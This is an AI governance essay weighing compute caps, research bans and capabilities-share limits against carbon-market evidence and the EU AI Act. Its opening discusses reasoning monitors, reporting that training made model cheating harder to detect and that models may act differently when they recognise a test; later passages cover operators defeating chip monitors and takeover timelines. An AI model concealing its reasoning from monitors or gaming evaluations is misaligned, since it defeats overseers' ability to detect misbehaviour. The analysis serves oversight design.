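A badly written mandate could make a reasoning monitor less effective, whereas a ballast tank works equally well whatever the shipowner thinks of the rule. If a law required every developer to run a monitor and report how often it raises an alarm, the easiest way to produce a good report would be to train models until their reasoning looks innocent. In OpenAI's experiment, this practice made cheating harder to detect. The developer would comply with the law but lose much of the protection it was meant to provide.

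A better rule would test the monitor. In a hypothetical example, evaluators collect 1,000 cases in which a model is known to have misbehaved. The monitor catches 900 of them in the first year and 300 in the second, after a change in training. Both years would comply with a rule that only requires a monitor, but the second would violate a rule that requires the monitor to catch 80 percent of the cases. The 80 percent rule is still imperfect, since a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Embedded evaluators with access to the training code could help by checking it for penalties on what the model writes in its reasoning.

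The rule would also have to account for models that stop reasoning in words. Developers might find that models think more efficiently in internal numbers that people can't read. A mandate for readable reasoning would then hold back a more capable design, and its supporters would have to show that monitoring the model was worth the lost capability. If another method of detecting deception became more reliable, the mandate would sacrifice capability for little benefit. A requirement to detect a set share of known misbehaviour would let companies switch methods, but only if evaluators had a test that worked for both the old method and the new one.

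## How the two layers change each other's cost and effect

A government that already limits compute may want to add a targeted rule, such as a ban on one line of research. The rule could keep the compute limit effective for longer, or it could raise costs without reducing total compute. The outcome depends mostly on the type of compute limit and on how closely compute tracks harm.

### Why a uniform limit can be cheapest

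If every unit of an activity does the same harm, letting people cut the units they value least reduces the harm with the smallest total loss. Suppose a country uses compute to generate videos and to automate AI research, and wants to cut its total use by 12 units. Companies drop their least valuable work first, so each further unit cut loses more value. Let q1 be the units cut from video and q2 the units cut from AI research. The last unit cut loses q1 in value from video and 2·q2 from AI research, so the total loss is q1²/2 + q2².

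The total cost is lowest when the last unit given up costs the same in both uses, because otherwise the country could save money by shifting part of the cut from one to the other. That happens when video gives up 8 units and AI research gives up 4, at a total cost of 48. The government doesn't need to know these costs in advance, because it can issue permits for the remaining compute and let companies trade them. The price will settle at 8, and companies will give up any use worth less than that.

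If a targeted rule then requires AI research to give up at least 6 units, video has to give up only 6. The total reduction is still 12, but the cost rises to 54. If the two uses are equally harmful, the rule adds 6 to the cost without reducing harm any further.

The result changes if each unit of AI research does three times as much harm as a unit of video. The cap alone then avoids 20 units of harm at a cost of 2.40 per unit, and the cap with the targeted rule avoids 24 at 2.25 per unit. A stricter cap could also avoid 24 units of harm without a targeted rule, but it would have to cut total compute by 14.4 units and would cost about 69.

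A targeted rule is therefore worth adding when compute is a poor measure of harm and the government knows which use is more harmful. If officials got this wrong and took 10 units from video, the cost would still be 54, but they would avoid less harm than the cap alone does.

| Policy | Cut in video | Cut in AI research | Cost | Harm avoided | Cost per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate cap alone | 8 | 4 | 48 | 20 | 2.40 |
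| Cap, with at least 6 units from AI research | 6 | 6 | 54 | 24 | 2.25 |
| Cap, with at least 10 units from video | 10 | 2 | 54 | 16 | 3.38 |

With these costs, the rule on AI research lowers the cost per unit of harm only if AI research is more than twice as harmful as video. A government would need fairly good evidence to be sure of that.

The argument for a uniform limit supports an aggregate cap with tradable permits, but not a per-run ceiling, which blocks large runs and allows small ones regardless of their value.

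### The waterbed effect

In the example, the rule made AI research give up two more units, and video companies used them instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. It happens because AI research needs fewer permits, so the permit price falls from 8 to 6 and video companies buy permits they otherwise wouldn't have bought.

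This happens only because the cap fixes the total. If the government instead taxed compute at 8 per unit, video companies would give up 8 units with or without the rule, so the rule would raise the total reduction from 12 units to 14. A government with a cap could get the same result by cancelling two permits when it adopts the rule. The effect also disappears if companies use less compute than the cap allows, because spare permits are then worth nothing.

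A per-run ceiling has no waterbed effect because runs do not draw on a shared allowance. If a ban on one training method stops a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nobody gains the right to exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The idle chips may become cheaper to rent, which could encourage other runs below the ceiling, but those runs won't necessarily use all the compute that the ban freed.

### Tradable compute permits

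In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market in permits for the compute that companies use to run AI models. They want to reduce energy use and help universities and small companies, which could profit from using compute more efficiently. They are not trying to prevent dangerous AI, and a market for that purpose would need a different design.

One way to distribute permits is grandfathering, which gives each company permits for a fraction of the compute it used in the past. If the fraction were 90 percent, a company that had used 10^27 FLOP would receive permits for 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The companies that had trained the most would get the most permits. They would also have a reason to use more compute beforehand if they expected the scheme.

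Emissions markets more often use benchmarking, in which the regulator decides only how efficient production must be and a company's allowance grows with its output. An AI company that answered twice as many questions would get twice as many permits. This encourages efficiency but doesn't limit total compute unless the government also fixes the total number of permits.

If the same permits covered both training and inference, a targeted rule that reduced inference could free permits for training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a company with OpenAI's traffic uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer questions, and that training a leading model takes nearly as much. If a new law against some consumer uses halved that inference, the company could spend 5 × 10^26 FLOP of permits on training or sell them to a rival. A law meant to reduce harm could then lead to a more powerful model. Separate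 caps for training and inference would prevent this. A per-run ceiling alongside a shared cap would at least stop anyone from putting all the spare permits into one run.

Emissions markets often let companies save permits for later, but saving compute permits would be riskier. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a permit saved for two years would allow nine times as much effective compute as when it was issued. Compute permits should therefore probably expire quickly.

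Bornstein and Bedi also suggest a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. This would penalise harm more directly than a permit does. But a lost deposit is a small penalty for a catastrophe, and some harms might appear only after the developer has its money back.

### Evidence from electricity markets

Economists have studied overlapping rules closely in the electricity industry, where many governments both limit carbon emissions and support renewable power. Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, modelled American electricity production over two periods, of 5 and 20 years, with renewable power becoming cheaper as companies did research and gained experience. They adjusted six policies so that each reduced emissions by 4.8 percent, and compared the costs.

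| Policy | Cost relative to an emissions price |
|---|---|
| Price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.41 |
| Tax on fossil-fuel electricity | 1.61 |
| Required share of renewable power | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for producing renewable power | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewables research | 12.49 |

The emissions price was the cheapest policy because it rewarded every way of reducing emissions, including burning gas instead of coal and using less electricity. A research subsidy achieves little until the research produces results, so research spending had to rise by more than 4,000 percent to reach the target in time. The research subsidy was the most expensive policy under every set of assumptions Fischer and Newell tried, costing between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the emissions price.

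A combination nevertheless did better than any single policy. With a 50 percent research subsidy and a small payment for renewable power, the emissions price needed for the same reduction fell from $7 to $4.50. The package gained $40 million a year, before counting any benefit to the climate, whereas the emissions price alone cost $240 million. The subsidies helped because companies in the model captured only half the value of their research, so they did too little of it. By themselves, the two subsidies reduced emissions by only 1.4 and 0.3 percent, so most of the reduction still came from the emissions price.

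Adding a policy can also be wasteful. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2009), in *Green Serves the Dirtiest*, modelled the German electricity market with a cap that cut emissions by 25 percent, then added a quota that raised the share of renewable power by ten percentage points.

| | Cap alone | Cap and renewables quota |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | 13% | 23% |
| Price of a ton of carbon dioxide | €20 | €8 |
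| Electricity price, compared with no policy | +12% | +4% |
| Output from lignite, compared with no policy | −41% | −31% |
| Cost | €1.1 billion | €2.2 billion |

The quota doubled the cost and left emissions unchanged. It also helped power stations that burn lignite, the dirtiest fuel in the model. The quota lowers both the price fossil-fuel producers receive for electricity and the price of carbon dioxide permits. The lower electricity price hurts these producers equally per unit of electricity, but the lower permit price helps the dirtiest most because they need the most permits. Lignite output rose by 17 percent compared with the cap alone, while output from gas almost halved.

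Böhringer and Rosendahl (2011) also found substantial extra costs when they simulated the same combination for the whole European Union. A compute cap could have a similar side effect. If a targeted rule made permits cheaper, it would most benefit companies that need many permits for each dollar they earn, which could be the developers training the largest models.

These results are consistent with Fischer and Newell's. Their subsidies corrected a second problem, underinvestment in research, while the German quota had none to correct. Böhringer and Rosendahl accept that renewable power may have other benefits, such as energy security, and treat the extra €1.1 billion as their price. Both studies are simulations, so their explanations of the mechanism are more reliable than their estimates of its size.

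A change in the rules can weaken the waterbed effect, as it did in the European Union's emissions market. Before a 2018 reform, the cap fixed the number of allowances, and companies could save unused ones. If a country closed a coal plant, another company could eventually use the plant's allowances. Since 2019, the EU has moved some allowances due for auction into a reserve whenever companies have held more than 833 million spare ones. Since 2023, it has cancelled allowances in the reserve above a limit. If a plant closes while the surplus is large, the EU therefore cancels some allowances, and total emissions fall.

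The economist Grischa Perino described this in 2018 as a temporary puncture in the waterbed, because the reserve takes in allowances only while there is a large surplus. In a later model, Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed that timing can even reverse the effect. If a government announces that it will close coal plants in ten years, companies expect allowances to become cheaper and save fewer of them now. Fewer then enter the reserve, so the EU cancels fewer. A compute market that cancelled unused permits immediately would avoid this problem.

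### The case for technology-specific policy

Some researchers think economists expect too much from uniform policies. Christian Azar and Björn Sandén argued in 2011 that no policy is entirely neutral, so governments should consider how specific a policy should be. A carbon price mainly helps technologies that are already close to competitive, so it would have done little for solar panels when they were very expensive. Subsidies for solar power, however, created a market in which manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply.

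Paul Lehmann and Patrik Söderholm argued more narrowly in 2018 that separate support for each renewable technology can be cost-effective if the technologies differ in how much producers learn from one another, or in the damage they do to their surroundings. This resembles the worked example, in which a targeted rule was worthwhile because a unit of AI research did more harm than a unit of video.

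In their review of technology agreements, de Coninck and colleagues point out further problems that a carbon price doesn't solve. Governments can't credibly promise what the price will be in 20 years, so companies may hesitate to invest. A landlord who chooses a building's heating system may not pay the energy bills. Separate problems generally need separate policies, but a mandate on its own misses cheap emissions cuts in other industries. The review concludes that mandates are most likely to be cost-effective when they complement a flexible limit on emissions.

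The review makes a partial exception for industries where emissions trading is difficult to run. In AI, the closest equivalent may be small specialised models, which can be dangerous even when they use too little compute to fall under a general limit.

A targeted policy can also make it easier to tighten the general limit later. De Coninck and colleagues expect better technology to make strict emissions targets cheaper and more acceptable to the public. In the German simulation, the permit price fell by 60 percent. A government could have responded by lowering the cap, in which case the quota would have helped to reduce emissions. A general policy that is too weak may also be a reason for targeted cooperation. *International Cooperation on Climate-Friendly Technologies* finds that when carbon taxes are lower than the damage from emissions, countries should do more research than they would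 choose separately. A weak compute limit might likewise strengthen the case for joint safety research.

Agreements can also work against each other. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, which governments had agreed to phase out to protect the ozone layer. The credits reportedly gave factories a reason to keep making the refrigerant. A fund that paid companies to shut down dangerous AI projects could similarly encourage them to start such projects.

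Two agreements may also count the same reduction twice. *Agreement on technology?* (De Coninck, Bakker and colleagues, 2007) considers a hypothetical agreement to build power plants that capture their carbon dioxide. China and India could have counted the plants it required toward their targets under a separate emissions agreement, then sold the spare credits to other countries. Running both agreements under one treaty would make double counting easier to prevent, but officials would still need a common unit. A promise to supply biofuel is already hard to convert into tons of carbon dioxide, and the closure of a research programme would probably be harder to convert into FLOP, because nobody knows what the researchers would have discovered.

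### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, but the danger from compute depends on how a developer uses it. A thousand training runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^27, yet the single large run could produce a much more capable model. If companies can trade permits under an aggregate compute cap, the company planning the large run might buy them, because it may be willing to pay the most. The cheapest way to meet the cap could therefore also be the most dangerous.

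Innovation also affects a compute cap differently from a carbon cap. Cheaper solar power makes a carbon cap easier to meet without making each ton of carbon more harmful. More efficient training methods let a developer do more with each compute permit, including more dangerous things. Fischer and Newell's case for subsidising research applies fairly well to AI safety and verification, because a company that pays for this work shares the benefits with everyone else. It doesn't apply to research on training efficiency, because those methods weaken the cap when they spread to other developers.

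The electricity models also assume that everyone obeys the cap, which is why an extra rule can't reduce emissions any further. Governments can't assume that everyone will obey a compute cap. If inspectors overlook a secret data centre, a whistleblower who reports banned research might still lead them to it. A single violation could also do far more harm than slightly exceeding a carbon cap, which makes the climate slightly warmer, because one illegal training run might create a system that nobody can control. Some overlap between rules is therefore worthwhile in AI even where it would be wasteful in electricity.

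### How research limits and a compute ceiling affect each other

Research limits can make a compute ceiling less burdensome, because governments don't have to lower it as quickly. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's limits would have to fall within two years to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and one undeclared H100. If research limits slowed that progress to threefold every two years, the ceiling would only have to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and people could still keep five undeclared H100s. A university could then go ahead with a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the lower ceiling would have blocked. Governments would have to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks of the research ban, including the harmless discoveries it would prevent.

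A ceiling may also slow the development of methods that show their value only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argued, but it makes efficiency more valuable to everyone under the limit. Bornstein and Bedi think efficiency has already become more valuable in China, where American export controls restricted access to the best chips. DeepSeek responded by improving compression and building models that use only part of their network at a time, and it came close to the performance of leading models at a fraction of the cost.

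This is only one example, and DeepSeek might have made the same improvements just to save money. But it fits Barnett's prediction that researchers under a lasting limit would look for ways to get more out of small runs. A strict ceiling could therefore increase the need for research limits.

### One monitoring system for both

Much of the cost of a compute ceiling comes from finding chips and putting inspectors in data centres. Once governments have paid for this, adding some targeted rules is relatively cheap. Suppose finding and registering chips costs 100 a year, counting FLOP another 20, and checking training methods another 30. A ceiling alone would cost 120 and a rule on training methods alone would cost 130. Together they would cost 150, compared with 250 for two separate systems.

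*The Closing Window* supports the idea behind this invented example, arguing that governments would need largely the same infrastructure to steer AI development as to halt it. To require a particular safety technique during training, they would still need to know where the chips were and how they were being used. The saving would be smaller for research that needs few chips, because inspectors would have to interview researchers or rely on whistleblowers. According to the paper, comprehensive monitoring of training is also less useful for policies that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

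When both rules rely on the same monitoring system, its failures are more serious. Suppose a secret training run breaks both the compute ceiling and a ban on one method, and each rule's inspectors have a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their checks are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If they depend on the same sensors, both could miss it as often as 20 percent of the time. Governments should therefore spend some of the money they save by sharing a system on evidence that doesn't come from chips, such as interviews and reports from protected whistleblowers.

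If chip monitoring failed, the remaining options would also have more serious drawbacks. States that no longer trusted the monitoring equipment could demand to see everything that runs on each other's chips, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would verify compliance with both rules on those chips but end useful inference there, including work that neither rule was meant to stop.

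### How one failure leads to others

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A table in the paper shows which could directly cause others or make them worse, and how hard each would be to reverse. The entries below are the most relevant to combining a compute limit with targeted rules.

| Failure | Could directly cause | Could make worse | Reversing it |
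|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can't track existing chips | Development of catastrophically dangerous models | Distributed training, algorithmic progress, failed research limits, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement | Difficult |
| Operators defeat chip monitoring | Development of dangerous models, refusal of inspections | Distributed training | Possible |
| Research limits fail | Distributed training, algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI | None listed | Difficult |
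| States refuse international inspections | Failed research limits, development of dangerous models | All three failures of hardware control | Possible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Public release of dangerous or autonomous models | Failed research limits | Almost impossible |

In this scheme, research limits matter mainly because they protect the compute ceiling. Eight of the 15 failures could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. Failed research limits lead to that outcome indirectly, through distributed training, algorithmic progress and new approaches to AI, all of which let developers get around the ceiling.

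Refusal of inspections is connected to more of the other problems than any other failure. Eight failures could cause it or make it more likely, including weak chip monitoring and lobbying by AI companies. The paper classes refusal as reversible because states can accept inspections later, but the damage in the meantime may be permanent, since researchers can't unlearn a training method they found while inspectors were absent. This is a good reason to agree on inspections before deciding exactly which research to restrict.

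The table reflects Peter Barnett's judgement. It shows how one failure could lead to another, but not how likely that is or how much stronger one safeguard would have to be to make up for the loss of another.

Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody has a reliable way to prove that the developer has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Inspectors would therefore have to check inference as well as training, and governments would have to supervise even small clusters that could run the model.

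If the model could also do AI research, enforcing the research limits would depend on the same chip inspections that had failed to stop its training.

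## Limits on the share of compute spent on capabilities research

A single rule can require a company to account for all its computing but restrict only the part spent on capabilities research, meaning research and development that makes AI systems more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would record what its chips were doing, and an independent auditor would check the record. A cap would limit the share of computing time spent on capabilities research, and the company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

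Supporters call this "pacing", which means controlling how fast AI develops without necessarily stopping it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word means in practice. Larsen and Dean, writing for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, give one of the more specific answers. They published it quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

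### From computing logs to a public figure

Each company would keep a database of the jobs its chips run, recording who started each job, the type of chip and the chip-hours used. For research jobs, the company would also record the code and datasets. For customer use, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the conversation is later used for training.

The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the share of compute used for each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

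Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer conversations used for training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
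| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total falls by 46 percentage points. Customers get 32 of them, and misuse classifiers and other research get 7 each.

Suppose this company has a million H100s. In two weeks they provide 336 million chip-hours, and the share cap cuts the part spent on capabilities from 222 million to 67 million. At the chip speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 67 million chip-hours is still about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 200 times the draft's ceiling for a training run. Unlike a per-run ceiling, a share cap would let the company train a very large model, as long as it cut back on other capabilities research.

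### What counts as capabilities research

The cap applies to a fraction:

capabilities share = chip-hours spent on capabilities ÷ total chip-hours

Inspectors can measure total compute, a general quantity, without knowing what any job is for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. But the numerator, compute spent on capabilities research, depends on a targeted definition. If half of the 11 percent that the company reports as other research made its models more capable, the true share would be 25.5 percent instead of 20, even if the company had counted every chip-hour correctly.

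Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities. This includes compute used for experimenting on algorithms and data, creating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI within the company for any of these tasks.

Compute used to answer a customer's question normally falls outside the cap, but it counts as capabilities research if the company trains on the conversation or a paraphrase of it. Otherwise, a company could produce training data and report the work as customer service.

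Some safety research also makes a model more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count this work as capabilities research, so a company near its cap would have to give up other capabilities research to do it. The cap could therefore discourage some useful safety work.

Larsen and Dean also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, which leaves it unclear whether research with a small effect would qualify. They say a crisp definition is difficult, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to make their models much more capable.

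*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a more detailed definition. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up AI progress. They exempt only narrow kinds of safety work and product development, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. Counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule, and they would consider dropping the exemptions if auditors found them too hard to judge.

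They also think it is unimportant how jobs that need very little compute are classified. This is reasonable for accounting, but the whole approach is limited because many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed so little hardware that a company with a million chips could do similar work under almost any share cap.

### How much time a cap might buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate from their own modelling that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by recursive self-improvement) by about a year. The estimate assumes that the explosion would otherwise happen, and that the cap takes effect on time and holds.

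A simpler calculation gives a similar delay. A cut from 66 to 15 percent reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. *From AGI to ASI* estimated that larger investment and better chips together multiply compute by 3.75 a year. If the company's total compute grew that fast, its capabilities compute would return to its old level after ln(4.4)/ln(3.75) years, or a little over 13 months. This doesn't confirm the earlier estimate of the delay, because the calculation leaves out speedups from AI doing the research, and a real company might start from a share other than 66 percent.

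The bigger uncertainty is whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability will speed up research by less than the last. METR, after studying private data at Anthropic, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration in the company's progress. If Naam is right, the cap would sacrifice useful research to delay an intelligence explosion that wasn't about to happen.

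If progress is very fast, a cap might come too late. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Making a cap a legal requirement could easily take longer. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that no US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and estimated that a new one would take four to six years to become enforceable. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. A cap starting in January 2027 would probably depend on companies adopting it voluntarily.

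Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement or Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own proposal for a deal between the United States and China.

### Checking the disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) sets out two jobs for an auditor: checking that the company describes its visible compute correctly, and making sure that it has no hidden compute. Lifland argues that almost every way of slowing AI development needs both checks. If a rule delayed a company's internal use of new models, for instance, the company could evade it by running them on chips the auditor didn't know about.

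Larsen and Dean say their basic accounting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even with those incentives. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent on capabilities, the most the cap allows, could really be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent over the cap.

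Part of the checking would be public. Each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If each of the 30 draws were independent, a mislabelled project that used 10 percent of the compute classed this way would have a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, while one that used 1 percent would have a 26 percent chance.

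Physical measurements could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running a model. A monitor fitted only to recordings of permitted work detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

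Those are good results for a treaty that bans training but allows inference, but if each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that an operator who secretly trains a model during the initial recording can make the monitor miss later training without any warning. The method is less useful for a share cap, because the cap permits some training and a chip's electrical current presumably can't show whether the model being trained is a misuse classifier or a more capable product. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that technical tools for verifying a training pause aren't ready to deploy.

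For now, auditors would therefore have to rely heavily on access that companies grant them. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary and that the company could narrow it once an audit threatened to constrain training. Funding is also a problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI processing, and that OpenAI, whose agents were under investigation, paid for it. California has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028, a year after Larsen and Dean want their cap to start.

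### The August proposals

The AI Futures Project had suggested other ways to slow US companies three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options, from the easiest to carry out to the most difficult:

| Option | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to outside customers | Suitable only as a stopgap |
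| Minimum shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Gains most of the time while AI is less capable |
| Older models for research | AI that assists with AI research must be at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Outside assessors must put existential risk below 1% a month | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

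The minimum shares would leave 5 percent for capabilities research, a third of what the November cap allows. But 7 percent of compute is idle in the November example, so a company could meet both minimums only if idle chips didn't count toward the total.

The August proposal also avoids much of the argument over definitions. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether each safety project improved capabilities, because the company would publish the results and most of the code. A company that did capabilities research in these projects would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments, since publication would reveal them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent only if the work produced safety progress without too much capabilities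 progress.

These minimums were modelled on the assumption that the published safety work would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capabilities research. This assumption doubles the effective share from 5 to 10 percent. Any estimate of the delay from a share cap depends on a similar guess about how much the exempt work helps capabilities.

Lifland and colleagues would prefer a well-run limit on risk to a constant limit on compute share. A constant share slows progress mostly early on, and they would rather slow it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A limit on risk would also reward a company for choosing a safer design. But assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure from companies, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are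 harder to abuse in this way because the same number applies to everyone.

In August, the group advised choosing either minimum shares or the rule on older models. By late November, Lifland and Dean favoured combining a share cap with such a rule, if it was politically feasible. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), they argue that the cap would slow progress immediately, while the rule on older models would have greater long-term benefits.

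### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Once AI crossed that threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This fits the institute's preference for policies that have few downsides if the danger never appears.

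This approach would have smaller downsides than an immediate cap if severe risks turn out to be far away. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing is worthwhile even then. Officials might also recognise the threshold too late. Lifland and colleagues warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one. Both groups want the government to prepare now, and regular compute disclosures would be useful under either plan. A company that already had working logs and auditors could adopt a cap much faster than one that had to set up logging and find auditors during an emergency.

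### Growing compute under a fixed share

A share cap costs less than a general compute limit because companies can keep buying chips and earning money from them. In the example, customers get more than two and a half times as much compute as before. Companies would still lose the revenue that better models would have brought in, though ChinaTalk argues that revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

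The cap also restricts the small experiments that a per-run ceiling doesn't cover. Lifland warns that if a rule delays only training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods, and the next permitted run could bring a sudden jump in capability. Limiting all capabilities compute would slow the development of those methods too.

However, a fixed share lets the amount of capabilities research grow with the company. Under a 20 percent cap, a company can add one chip for capabilities research for every four it adds for other purposes. If the cap ended, a company could also move the chips serving customers back to research. In the example, returning to its old allocation would more than triple the company's capabilities compute.

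The AI Futures Project's international plan would hold back software progress while the world built massive amounts of compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal collapsed, that hardware could make an intelligence explosion much faster. Lifland and colleagues accept the problem but think it matters less for domestic pacing, which they expect to gain about a year at most. That is a fair reply for a one-year cap, but the objection becomes stronger each time a government extends the cap.

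Another option, which *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends, is a hard limit on each company's total research compute instead of a limit on the share. Capabilities research then couldn't grow just because a company bought more chips for its customers. Auditors would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, and the company could still move the extra chips to research if the limit ended. Like a per-run ceiling, a hard limit would have to fall as methods improved.

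## How existing AI laws combine the two kinds of rule

Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds to trigger testing and reporting requirements rather than capping compute, and have written targeted rules for particular uses alongside them. The most developed example is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024.

The Act defines AI broadly. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers logic-based programs as well as machine learning, but leaves out some simpler software. Most systems that meet the definition have no further duties. The others fall into one or more of these groups:

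| Group | What brings a system or model in | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A listed practice, such as social scoring | Ban |
| High-risk systems | Use in a listed area, such as education or policing, or as a safety component of certain products | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited-risk systems | Uses such as chatbots | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
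| General-purpose models | Ability to do many tasks, with 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Evaluations, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Compute matters only in the last two rows. The other three depend on what a system does or where people use it.

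### The 10^25 presumption

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, still gives that figure.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

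The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and its reach, which the Act presumes is high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

These procedures can correct both false positives and false negatives, which a plain FLOP limit can't do. They will probably correct false positives better, because a developer knows its own model and has a strong reason to object to unnecessary duties, while the Commission must first discover that a small model is dangerous.

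The Act also counts compute that most estimates leave out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP running a large model to produce training data, then 5 × 10^24 FLOP training a smaller model on it. The smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Counting synthetic data closes part of the distillation gap, provided the company keeps honest records of where its data came from.

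The rule for modified models is more lenient. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^25 FLOP, or a hundred times the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty. This spares businesses that adapt a model for their own use from those duties. But fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so compute is a poor measure of how much a modification increases risk.

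### Bans that don't depend on compute

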